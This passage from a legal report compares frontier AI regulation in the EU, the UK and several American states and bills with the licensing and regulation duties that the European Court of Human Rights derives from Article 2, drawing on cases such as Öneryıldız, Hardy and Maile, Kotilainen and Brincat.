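| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it | Same models | Published July 2025 | No; signing is one way to show compliance with the Act |
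| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Above 10²⁶ operations; "large" means annual revenue above $500 million | In effect since January 2026 | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies that certify AI, and developers that use them | None based on computing power in the 2025 version | Enactment unconfirmed | Certification voluntary in the 2025 version |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | None based on computing power in the 2025 version | Enactment unconfirmed | Only if enacted |
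| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Close to SB 53 after amendment | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | From that date |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Framework similar to SB 53; exact figures unconfirmed | Adopted; annual audits begin in 2028 | Yes |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies that signed | None; depends on signature | Signed 29 September 2026 | No |
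| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Above 10²⁶ operations, adjustable by regulation | Before two House committees | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced AI | A list of capabilities | Introduced in both houses of Congress, September 2026 | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 | Large developers in the company's June framework | June framework: above 10²⁵ operations, plus a revenue or research-spending test | Company proposal | No |
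| Amodei's outline of 30 November 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | No computing figure reported | Published essay | No |

A summary of Tam's November 2026 overview of American law, published by the trade outlet PYMNTS, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois and a narrower one in Connecticut. It does not mention SB 813 or AB 1405. California may still have passed them, but the omission is a reason not to count them as binding law.

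*'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes the White House Accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, and names its signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. President Trump called it "morally binding". Under *Öneryıldız*, a state has to make practical measures compulsory, so the Accord could at most supplement a legal framework.

The most detailed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) dates its introduction to 23 July 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) gives June, perhaps because the two lead sponsors had released a longer discussion draft that month. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will both lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027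 unless Congress passes them first, but sponsors can reintroduce them.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have won both chambers and seem eager to act on AI, but that it is unclear how. Any bill would also have to get past a president who has resisted regulation. A separate Senate draft was under negotiation in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

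A federal statute could therefore weaken the existing laws in the table. The June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts federal law displacing state law only where Congress has passed strong rules, and only for the functions those rules cover. Amodei took a similar position in November. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

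Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he calls "an early outline", names five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and pacing development so that safety can keep up. He rejects a general pause. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

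These instruments are hard to compare. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that countries and American states disagree on key definitions and on scope. The choice of threshold matters for Article 2 in two ways.

Regulations must fit the level of potential risk to life, and revenue is a poor measure of that risk. A company with generous investors and few customers could train a very dangerous model and still fall below a $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic's June framework would partly address this by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). A computing threshold comes closer to measuring danger, but it too misses unusually capable smaller models. The European Commission can designate models below its computing threshold, which is a sensible safeguard.

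The other difficulty is that SB 53 and the June discussion draft count a risk as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, while Article 2 protects every individual life. A Convention state that copied such a definition would still need other laws, such as rules on product safety or medical devices, for AI that might kill people one at a time.

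### Which of them the Court could judge

The Court can judge only Convention states. This report includes the American laws and proposals as models for comparison because a Convention state could adopt similar rules and many of the leading developers are American.

The Court can also ask less of a European state when the developer works abroad. France can regulate the sale and use of a San Francisco laboratory's models in France, but it cannot inspect the laboratory as it could one in Paris. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court for the view that a state is responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause in other countries. The Strasbourg Court has been much more cautious. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), it refused to let young people in Portugal sue other states over their greenhouse gas emissions.

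The EU AI Act can be measured by this standard only indirectly, through the EU's member states. All 27 of them are parties to the Convention, but the EU is not, so nobody can bring a case against it in Strasbourg. Under *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the Court presumes that a member state has respected the Convention if it did no more than carry out a strict obligation under EU law. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection of Convention rights was manifestly deficient. The presumption does not apply where EU law leaves the state a choice. A complaint that France had failed to protect life from a frontier model might therefore depend on how much room the AI Act had left France to do more.

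The United Kingdom, a Convention state outside the EU, has no such protection. Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier developers, has its headquarters in London. The UK Government (2026) listed no frontier AI bill in its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) called in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

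The lack of a dedicated statute would not by itself put the United Kingdom in breach, because the Court is flexible about the form that rules take. In a case about a death, the government could point to existing laws, such as those on computer misuse and product safety. It would have to show that these general laws dealt with the particular dangers of frontier models, and the committee's report would make it hard to argue that nobody had pointed out the problem.

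## Must the activity be licensed, and what must be settled before a licence is given?

Licensing is the first of the five subjects that the Court listed in *Öneryıldız*. A licence is permission from a public authority, without which an activity may not begin or continue. No frontier AI law in the EU, another Convention state or an American state is known to require one, so how these laws compare with Article 2 depends heavily on whether Article 2 does.

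### Two readings of "must govern the licensing"

On a strict reading of the requirement that rules govern licensing, every hazardous activity needs a licence, because otherwise there would be no licensing for the rules to govern. On a flexible reading, a state may control the activity by other means, and must regulate licensing only if it uses licensing.

The wording favours the strict reading. The Court wrote "must" and listed licensing with operation and supervision, which no state could leave out just because it preferred other methods. Licensing is also the only item on the list that necessarily comes before the activity starts. Without it, the state may have no chance to intervene until people are already in danger.

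The case law favours the flexible reading. The Court is not known to have found a breach of Article 2 solely because an activity had no licence. It repeated the formula in *Budayeva*, which concerned mudslides, a natural hazard that cannot be licensed. *Brincat*, the asbestos case, concerned how Malta had protected and informed the workers. The margin of appreciation also supports the flexible reading, since inspections and a power to stop the activity may protect people as well as a licence would.

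The flexible reading is probably the better account of what the Court has decided so far. But the rules must fit the level of risk, and states have a narrower margin for man-made hazards. If an activity could cause great and irreversible harm soon after it starts, inspecting it later is a poor substitute for deciding beforehand whether to allow it. In that case, the two readings lead to nearly the same result. The state need not call its decision a licence, but a public authority must be able to refuse permission before the danger arises. This is an inference from the case law, and the Court has not said it in those terms.

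### *Hardy and Maile*: a framework that passed

The European Court of Human Rights gave one of its most detailed descriptions of an acceptable framework in *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012). Two residents of Milford Haven, a Welsh harbour town, objected to two liquefied natural gas terminals, Dragon and South Hook. They relied on Articles 2 and 8, but the Court examined the complaint under Article 8 alone. The judgment is therefore only indirect evidence of what Article 2 requires, though the Court has since said that largely the same principles apply under both articles in environmental cases.

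The residents feared that a collision in the harbour would release gas from a tanker and cause a fire or an explosion. They did not claim that the terminals were dangerous in normal operation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, had found that a gas cloud from a ship at the jetty could engulf densely populated areas, including the town. But it lacked the data to say how likely this was, and its analysis remained incomplete.

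Several controls applied to the terminals and their ships:

| Control | Responsible body | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | Local planning authorities | Building the terminals, after an environmental impact assessment |
| Hazardous substances consent | Hazardous substances authority, with advice from the HSE and the port authority | Keeping dangerous quantities of gas on the site |
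| Major-accident regulations | HSE and Environment Agency Wales | Preventing accidents, safety reports and emergency plans |
| Certification of ships | Maritime and Coastguard Agency | Whether tankers met international standards |
| Port by-laws and directions | Milford Haven Port Authority | Safe movement of ships in the harbour |

The operators needed both planning permission and hazardous substances consent, and had to apply for each separately. The HSE could not veto either. The authority deciding on hazardous substances consent had to consult the HSE and take account of its advice, but could weigh the risk against other planning considerations.

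The residents' best argument was that this division of labour had left a gap. The HSE assessed the risks on shore and during unloading, but not those from ships approaching the jetty or moored there. A council report assigned the ships to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which thought primary responsibility passed to the port authority once a tanker entered the harbour. The port authority had tested the approach with its pilots on a ship simulator and was satisfied. Unlike the HSE, it had a commercial interest in the harbour, and the residents said it had never made the kind of quantitative assessment the HSE used. A Court of Appeal judge at first believed that the HSE had assessed a major release from a moored ship. When he learned that it had not, he said this did not change his conclusion.

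The European Court of Human Rights still found no violation. It started from the framework as a whole, which it called "coherent and comprehensive", and noted first that the developers needed planning permission before going ahead. It also noted the long environmental statements on both sites and the studies by the HSE and the port authority. The British courts had examined the alleged gap even though the residents had sued too late. The authorities did not need complete data on every aspect, and the Court would have intervened only for a "manifest error of appreciation".

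The authorities' power to revoke the consents also counted in the United Kingdom's favour. If new evidence showed a greater risk, the residents could ask the authorities to revoke or change the consents, and could go to court if they refused. The residents replied that authorities rarely use such powers, because they would have to admit a mistake and pay compensation, which here would have been impossibly large. The Court never fully answered this point. A licence for a frontier model could have the same weakness if revoking it meant compensating a company for a training run that had cost billions of dollars. A legislature could reduce the problem by stating from the outset that the licence lasts only while its conditions are met.

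*Hardy and Maile* suggests that a state can divide decisions about frontier AI among several agencies, need not insist on one method of assessing risk, and can let a voluntary code supplement binding rules. In that case, the port authority voluntarily followed a safety code and the Court counted this in the framework's favour, but the framework already made two consents compulsory.

The judgment is a less reliable guide to how much evidence is enough. The environmental statement for South Hook recorded that the British gas-shipping industry had gone nearly forty years without a major accident, and the Court of Appeal had evidence that no ship had ever had a major release into the open air. Frontier AI has no comparable record to support such confidence.

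### What an authority must find out first

In *Case of Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights set out three requirements under Article 8 for a state deciding complex questions of environmental and economic policy. The state must first carry out appropriate studies so that it can predict the effects and strike a fair balance. It must give the public access to the studies' conclusions. It must also allow people to appeal to a court if they think the authorities gave their interests too little weight.

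On paper, Turkey had done most of this before it let a company use cyanide to extract gold at Ovacık, near Bergama. The impact report took 27 months to prepare. Officials held a public meeting, and residents had access to the documents. The Ministry of the Environment approved the mine in October 1994. In May 1997, the Supreme Administrative Court considered the same report and other expert reports, and came to the opposite conclusion. The soil was permeable, the area was prone to earthquakes and the inhabitants used the groundwater. The experts had accepted the project partly because they trusted the company's good faith and the authorities' future monitoring.

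A careful study is therefore not enough if the decision relies on assurances that nobody has tested. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI by approving a model because its developer had promised to monitor it. In Bergama, the national court caught the problem, and Turkey lost in Strasbourg because its authorities did not obey the national court. They took four months to close the mine after being served with its judgment, and in 2002 the Council of Ministers let production continue by an unpublished decision.

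Turkey had also argued that the danger was hypothetical, since it might materialise only in twenty to fifty years. But the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 8 because the assessment procedure had identified dangerous effects that residents were likely to be exposed to. An official assessment can bring a distant risk within the Convention, at least under Article 8. This could matter for AI, where a regulator might identify a danger through its own tests long before anyone is hurt.

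*Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (28 October 2025) concerns the timing of the assessment. In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. The threat to the climate came mainly from the emissions that could follow if companies extracted the fuel and customers burned it. Two environmental organisations complained that Norway had not assessed those emissions before granting the licences.

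The European Court of Human Rights examined the case only under Article 8. It held that a state must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive assessment before it authorises an activity that may seriously harm people through climate change. The assessment must be made in good faith and use the best available science. For petroleum projects, it must at least quantify the expected emissions, including those from fuel burned abroad. The authorities must also check whether the project is compatible with the state's legal obligations on climate change, and consult the public while "all options are still open".

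Norway had not done all this by 2016, and the Court agreed that the process had not been fully comprehensive. But it found no violation, because a company needed a further approval before it could extract anything. An exploration licence gave the company no legitimate expectation of that approval. Norway's Supreme Court had said that the authorities must refuse approval if protecting the climate required it, and the government had promised to assess the emissions at that stage. However, the authorities could waive this later assessment, and several projects had apparently gone ahead without any study of their combustion emissions. The Court warned that widespread waivers could defeat the purpose of the safeguard.

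Frontier AI development also has stages, so a state could similarly let a company begin training after a limited assessment, provided that an authority had to approve the finished model before release and was free to refuse. However, the full assessment can be postponed only for dangers that arise after the second decision. Oil under the seabed does not harm the climate, but thieves can steal a model, or the model can cause damage, during training or testing. The authority would have to deal with those dangers before training began.

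A government could argue that the rule in *Greenpeace Nordic* does not extend to AI, because the Court framed it for the environment and climate change and supported it with recent opinions of other international courts on that subject. It is also unconfirmed whether the judgment is final. Still, the basic idea that studies must come before the decision was already in *Taşkın*, and it is not specific to climate.

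### After the licence: *Kotilainen*

*Kotilainen*, the Finnish school shooting case, was decided under Article 2, unlike *Hardy and Maile*, *Taşkın* and *Greenpeace Nordic*. The European Court of Human Rights treated the use of firearms as a dangerous activity for which the state must adopt and enforce regulations. It found no relevant defect in Finland's gun laws, even though local police forces had no national system for sharing information about past threats that had not led to criminal proceedings. Nor did it criticise the original decision to license the gun, for which the student had met the legal requirements and attended a personal interview.

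Finland's failure came later, when the police left the student with his gun. They had seen worrying material that he had posted online, interviewed him and considered taking the gun. He then killed ten people in Kauhajoki in 2008, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Finnish authorities failed to take the precautionary measure...* (2020), a press release on the judgment.

The Court found that Finland had not breached its operational duty, because the police could not have foreseen the attack, but that it had breached a separate duty of "special diligence". The authorities set the conditions for possessing a gun, so they had to intervene when they learned of facts that raised concrete suspicions about whether the owner still met them. Finnish law set a low threshold for the police to seize the gun as a precaution, and doing so would hardly have interfered with anyone's Convention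 rights.

A state can also breach Article 2 when it first grants permission. In *Gorovenky and Bugara v. Ukraine* (2012), which the European Court of Human Rights discussed in *Kotilainen*, an off-duty police officer had shot two people with his police gun. The Court found a violation because his superiors had issued the weapon in breach of national rules and had not properly assessed his personality, despite his disciplinary record.

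In his partial dissent in *Case of Kotilainen and Others v. Finland*, Judge Eicke (2020) warned that such tragedies create a risk of "regulatory overreach", in which judges use hindsight to devise rules that might have prevented the particular event. His concern is fair, especially as the majority found a violation without a causal link to the killings. But Finnish police already had the power to seize the killer's gun, and a Finnish court had held that they could and should have used it.

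If a state licensed frontier developers, *Kotilainen* would give it a reason to act on credible evidence that a company no longer met its safety conditions, without waiting for proof of an imminent disaster. The analogy is weaker if the regulator could only shut down a model that many businesses depend on, because the Court stressed that seizing the gun would have interfered little with other rights. A regulator would therefore be better placed if it could also take smaller steps, such as suspending one capability or pausing a training run.

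If a state does not license a dangerous activity at all, the better view is that the first question is whether its regulations were adequate. Under *Kotilainen*, the duty of special diligence might seem not to arise for such a state, because it has no licence conditions to uphold. But it would be strange if a state could reduce its responsibilities by controlling a dangerous activity less.

### What the enacted AI laws require instead

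An official's approval is a licence if the activity remains forbidden when the official does nothing, but not if the company may then go ahead.

The EU's notification requirement fails this test. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the computing threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will do so. The company may keep training the model and put it on the market without waiting for a reply. It may argue that the model does not present systemic risks, which affects the duties that apply, but it needs no permission either way.

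Under Article 93, the Commission can later request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company if it does not comply. This power would help a member state defend the framework on the flexible reading of *Öneryıldız*. It does not make the notification a licence, because the company may proceed until the Commission acts.

New York's requirement that large developers register with the state is not licensing, for much the same reason. Registration identifies the companies officials must deal with, but it amounts to licensing only if officials may refuse or cancel a registration because the company's plans are unsafe, and New York is not known to have given them that power. California's SB 53 relies on what developers publish and report. Illinois adds annual audits, but auditors can find fault with a company without deciding whether it may train its next model.

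### Proposals to approve or block a model

The proposals go further than the enacted laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how notification could gradually turn into licensing. Belfield wrote it when an American executive order still required developers to report large training runs. Companies would first notify the government, then submit a risk assessment before training, and eventually need a regulator's approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The regulator would decide again before release, and could demand more tests, better safeguards or further training of the model.

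Belfield would enforce the system partly through the supply of computer chips. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. Unlike an order to withdraw a finished model, this would give the regulator some control before training starts.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes a similar scheme, modelled on three American regulators. The aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design separately from its manufacture. The drug regulator follows a product from early research to its use by patients. The nuclear regulator requires a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. AI developers would need approval before training a model, before releasing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and before giving customers access through the developer's servers.

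The nuclear model fits *Greenpeace Nordic* best because permission to build a reactor does not include permission to run it. The drug model is also attractive, but it assumes that trials on a limited number of people can reveal most serious effects before general use, and nobody can yet assume the same of tests of frontier models.

The other proposals are political. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts with a prohibition that would last until a new federal agency is in place. Amodei's outline of November 2026 calls for risk assessments before training, with a power to block. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would let a court halt a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also let the federal government block unsafe models.

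| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Who must persuade | Power to stop or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Large training runs, then release | Regulator | Expected capabilities and risks, security, test plans; independent tests before release | The developer | Halt runs that break the rules; deny access to chips |
| Mark and Scher | Training, release of weights, access for customers | Government agency | Tests, threat modelling and analysis | The developer | Refuse permission at each gate; monitor later, as for drugs |
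| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A list of capabilities | Congress imposes the pause; the agency's later role is unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Those who want the pause to end | The pause itself |
| Amodei's outline | Planned training of the most advanced models | Unconfirmed | Risk assessment | Unconfirmed | Block the training |
| Anthropic's draft | A near-term risk above the set level | A court | Proof of that risk | Normally whoever seeks the order | Halt the model |

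The most important difference is who bears the burden of proof. In Belfield's scheme the developer bears it, because a training run should not take place unless the regulator can be assured that the risk is low enough. Under Anthropic's draft, doubt would normally be resolved in the developer's favour.

Amodei's proposal could create either a licensing requirement or a state veto. If a company had to wait for a favourable assessment before training, it would need a licence. If it could start training unless an authority objected in time, the state would have a veto, but an overworked or poorly informed authority could miss the deadline for using it.

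### Is a court order to halt a model a licence?

The power in Anthropic's draft is unlike a licence because a company would need nobody's permission to train or release a model. The court would become involved only once someone had evidence of a serious and fairly close danger. A state with only this power would have no recorded decision on whether the activity should have begun.

It is much closer to the operational duty, which usually protects identifiable people. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes extended that duty to members of the public whom nobody could have identified beforehand, notably when a state releases dangerous prisoners. An order against a model that was about to help attackers poison a city's water would also protect people nobody could identify beforehand.

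Even so, the power would fall short of the operational duty. Its casualty threshold is as hard to reconcile with Article 2 as SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, because neither the shooting at Kauhajoki nor the explosion at Ümraniye killed 50 people. A Convention state that copied the draft would need a further power for smaller threats. It would also have to interpret "near-term" broadly, since the Court treated the methane at Ümraniye as an immediate danger long before it exploded.

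The draft compares even less favourably with *Kotilainen*, because under it a court could not order a precaution based on doubts alone.

A high threshold for a complete shutdown can still be defended, provided that a regulator has lesser powers for less extreme cases. Halting a widely used model could do great damage to its users and its developer, and a judge may be poorly placed to weigh uncertain technical evidence at short notice. These reasons do not justify making the court order the only control.

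### Objections to licensing

Belfield concedes that developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after release. A regulator that approved a training run based on predictions might therefore give the public false confidence. The Court does not expect complete data before a decision, which partly answers this concern. A licence can also depend on things that an inspector can check today, such as how well the company protects its models from theft, and can require a second decision when test results are available. But if no test can show that a model is safe enough and the developer bears the burden of proof, the licensing system becomes a ban, which some supporters would welcome but should argue for openly.

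Critics also fear that the largest companies would capture the regulator. These companies can afford the paperwork, employ many of the experts who would design the tests, and would benefit if rivals could not get a licence. Belfield replies that frontier training runs are already too expensive for universities, start-ups and open-source groups, so a high computing threshold would burden only the largest companies. Such a threshold protects small developers from unnecessary costs, but it does little to limit influence over the regulator, which a handful of rich companies may exercise more easily. The threshold would also stop working if dangerous models became cheap to train, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would then be much less compelling.

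*Hardy and Maile* shows one way to limit the influence of an interested party. The Court accepted advice from a port authority with commercial interests, but the councils took the formal decisions, the HSE carried out its own studies on shore, and judges could review the result. An AI regulator that relied on developers for expertise would need similar checks from outside the industry.

Mark and Scher see delay as the most serious practical problem, because they think American rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress would first have to pass a statute, because American courts expect it to give an agency clear authority before the agency decides a question of major importance. Belfield answers that frontier training runs take months, and that companies plan them long in advance and already assess their risks internally. He estimated in 2024 that each company carries out only one or two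 such runs a year, which may no longer hold. A legal deadline for the regulator would help, so long as its silence did not count as approval. Otherwise, when the regulator had a backlog, companies could go ahead after merely notifying it.

In the United States, developers could argue that requiring a licence violates their freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a government licence to share an encryption program. The trial court treated his software as speech, but the case left no binding precedent. Even if the First Amendment applies, they expect courts to uphold a requirement for model approval as an administrative restriction with procedural safeguards. They consider secrecy rules for AI research much harder to defend, since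 the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

The First Amendment does not bind Convention states, but Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the Court said that Article 10 does not prohibit restraints before publication as such, although they call for the most careful scrutiny. A European licence would therefore be easier to justify if it covered the training and release of dangerous models but left scientists free to publish their research.

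Licensing is least effective for models that developers have already released openly, because anyone may have copied the weights and revoking a licence will not remove those copies. This is a strong reason to decide whether to license future models before their weights become public, just as the Court wanted Norway to consult people while pollution could still "realistically be prevented at source". For existing open models, a state has to rely on other measures, such as better defences against the attacks they make possible. Licensing new models is still worthwhile as long as they are more dangerous than those already in circulation. If open models become equally dangerous, licensing only the companies that keep their weights private will protect very few people.

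## Who must set the rules for starting and running the activity?

A licence determines whether an activity may begin. The next terms in the *Öneryıldız* formula, "setting up" and "operation", concern how the operator prepares the activity and then runs it. The Court has not defined either term. At Ümraniye, the ban on tips within 1,000 metres of housing was a rule on setting up, because a council could comply only by choosing a site far enough away. Draining the methane was a matter of operation, because the gas kept forming while the tip was in use.

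For a frontier model, setting up would by analogy include securing the computers, isolating them from the internet where necessary and planning the tests. Operation would cover training, the company's own use of the model and the service to customers. The two are harder to separate than at a rubbish tip, because training creates the hazard and a model may become dangerous partway through. OpenAI deals with this by dividing its work into stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. A state could regulate similarly, treating each new stage as a new setting up.

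### Rules that fit the hazard

*Erdal Muhammet Arslan and Others v. Türkiye* (2023), a case about earthquakes, shows how rules can suit a particular danger. A state cannot prevent earthquakes, but it can reduce the deaths they cause by regulating buildings. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, the Court expected local authorities to control where and how people build, and national authorities to inspect existing buildings. It also expected plans for informing the public and for rescue. The state must take such measures, but it does not have to guarantee that nobody will die.

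*Kolyadenko*, the reservoir case, shows that the rules may have to cover more than the installation. Russia had no clear framework for assessing the risks of running the reservoir or for applying technical standards to construction near it. The danger came from sudden releases of water, so rules that covered the dam but not the houses and obstructed river channel below it would not have addressed how the reservoir could kill people.

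By the same reasoning, rules for frontier AI should start from the ways a model could cause deaths, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attacking a hospital's computers, and should become stricter as the risk rises. Belfield concedes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. One solution is to use computing power to decide which companies the rules cover, and test results to decide what those companies must do.

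### Asbestos at Malta Drydocks

*Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014) concerned a state whose safety laws did not fit the hazard. For decades, workers at Malta's ship repair yard broke asbestos casing off machines, repaired them and insulated them again with asbestos from the yard's stores. The Malta Drydocks Corporation, which ran the yard, was state-owned from 1968 to 2003. The applicants were former workers and the family of a Mr Attard, who worked there from 1959 to 1974. He died in 2006, aged 61, of mesothelioma, a rare cancer associated with asbestos.

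The yard had already had a clear warning. Another worker, Paul Pellicano, had died of an asbestos disease in 1979, and ten years later a Maltese court held the yard responsible. The court's experts found the ventilation old and the masks inadequate. The applicants said the yard responded by assuring its employees that ventilation and fabric masks would protect them.

In *Case of Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), Malta argued that the dangers of asbestos had become internationally known only in the late 1970s, and that it had never ratified the 1986 international convention on the subject. The European Court of Human Rights was not persuaded, because such conventions follow years of negotiation and commercial interests had made it hard to get the harm of asbestos acknowledged. It looked instead at the scientific research. The applicants had listed hundreds of publications from 1930 onwards,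 many in British medical journals, and Maltese medical studies closely followed the British system. Maltese law also required the Superintendent of Public Health to keep up with such research and advise the government. The Court therefore found that Malta knew, or ought to have known, of the danger at least from the early 1970s.

By the same reasoning, a Convention state could not treat the lack of an international standard for AI as proof that nobody knew about a danger.

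Malta did have laws on safety at work, and it eventually passed laws on asbestos as well:

| Year | Maltese rules | Effect on asbestos work at the yard |
|---|---|---|
| 1953, amended several times | Dock safety regulations | None; they never mentioned asbestos |
| 1987 | Workplace health regulations | Approval for toxic materials and periodic air tests, but no mention of asbestos |
| 1994 | Ban on importing asbestos fibres | Did not deal with asbestos already in ships |
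| 2002–2006 | Specific rules on asbestos | Came when the applicants were leaving or had left |

The 1987 regulations were quite detailed about other dangers. They prohibited white phosphorus in matches, restricted lead in paint and specified substitutes for sand in sandblasting. The Court was prepared to assume that their general provisions on toxic materials covered asbestos too, but the Maltese government could not say whether the Superintendent had approved the use of asbestos, or show that anyone had ever tested the air in the workrooms. The regulations provided for hardly any other practical measures. The Court concluded that the law had not adequately regulated the asbestos work or provided for effective protection, and that even its limited safeguards seemed not to have been enforced.

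Specific legislation that came some fifteen years after Malta accepted that it knew of the risk could "hardly be seen as an adequate response". According to the commentary on Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the Court, this means that protective laws must come in time, contain practical measures and be put into effect.

The judgment is slightly weaker authority on Article 2 than it looks. The Court applied Article 2 only to Mr Attard's death, and he had left the yard thirteen years before the 1987 regulations. In his case, Malta failed because it had done nothing in the early 1970s. The Court's criticism of the later laws concerned the surviving workers, whose complaints it decided under Article 8. However, it examined all the complaints together and said that authorities must take the same practical measures under both articles, so it would probably have judged such laws the same way after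 a death.

### When practice can make up for missing law

Malta also argued that it had protected the workers in practice. In paragraph 112, the Court said it could not rule out in advance that a state might fulfil its obligations without the relevant legal provisions "in certain specific circumstances".

Malta's practice fell far short. The only measure the Court could identify was the distribution of masks, and the government could not say when this had happened. The judges saw examples of the masks, which appeared to be disposable. Malta argued that they had been adequate for their time and that the applicants had not shown that anything better existed. The Court relied instead on the experts in the Pellicano case, who had found that the yard's precautions did not take enough account of the science of the day. Workers had supposedly received an allowance for handling asbestos, but this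 did not help Malta's case. The government gave no details, and a Maltese court had already held that employees do not accept responsibility for harm just by agreeing to dangerous work.

A government that has no frontier AI statute would find it difficult to rely on paragraph 112 by pointing to its leading developers' safety policies. The Court was discussing the state's obligations, and the practice in *Brincat* was the state's own because the state was the employer. A private developer's precautions might reduce the danger, and the Court would no doubt take that into account, but they would not show that the government had acted.

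The United Kingdom would have a somewhat better case than most states. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation, which counts as a practical measure by the state, and its experts know much more about the hazard than the people who handed out masks in Malta. But the institute depends on the companies for access and cannot forbid a release. If a developer refused to cooperate and people died, the government could cite neither a law nor a practical measure in its defence.

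When Malta reported to the Council of Europe on how it was carrying out the judgment, it pointed to legislation as well as practice. The asbestos laws it cited dated from 2002 and 2003, more than ten years before the judgment.

### From state standards to voluntary promises

*Öneryıldız* requires regulations, but the Court has never said that officials must write every technical detail themselves. The state and the operator can divide the work in many ways.

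The state can write precise rules, such as the minimum distance between a waste tip and the nearest houses. Inspectors can easily check compliance with such rules, and operators have few excuses for breaking them. But an operator can obey every rule and still expose people to a danger the rules don't cover, as happened with asbestos in Malta.

The state can also set a goal and make the operator prove that it will meet it. This proof is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. After explosions on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, the United Kingdom made offshore operators submit safety cases and barred each installation from operating until the safety regulator had accepted its case. Nuclear power stations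 need safety cases too, and Belfield suggests that AI developers should prepare one before a frontier training run. The operator supplies the technical knowledge, but the regulator decides whether the argument is good enough.

A state can also require the operator to write and follow its own standards, without giving any authority the power to reject them. The state is least involved when the operator only makes voluntary promises, which it may abandon at any time.

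The test for whether a measure is compulsory should be whether the operator can lawfully reduce the protection by its own decision. It cannot do so if the law sets a minimum below which no policy may fall, or if an authority can reject a policy that is too weak. A statute that obliges a company to follow its own policy fails this test if the company is free to weaken the policy. The Court has not formulated this test, but it follows fairly naturally from the requirement that regulations make practical measures compulsory for "all those concerned".

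*Brincat* suggests that general law is unlikely to provide a sufficient minimum, even though a reckless company may have to pay damages under it whatever the company's policy says. From 1987, Maltese law required every employer to take all practicable steps, so far as was reasonable, to keep employees safe and to find out about hazards, yet the Court still found the legislation deficient. However, the Court did not discuss this general duty in its reasoning, and the government does not seem to have relied on it, so the case does not settle the point.

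### Where the AI instruments stand

Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These are binding goals with little technical detail. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies much of the detail. A company that signs it undertakes to:

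- write a safety and security framework, and keep it up to date;
- identify the systemic risks of its model, always considering weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- analyse those risks, partly by testing the model;
- define which levels of risk it will accept, and decide whether the model stays within them;
- put safety and security measures in place;
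- report the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models;
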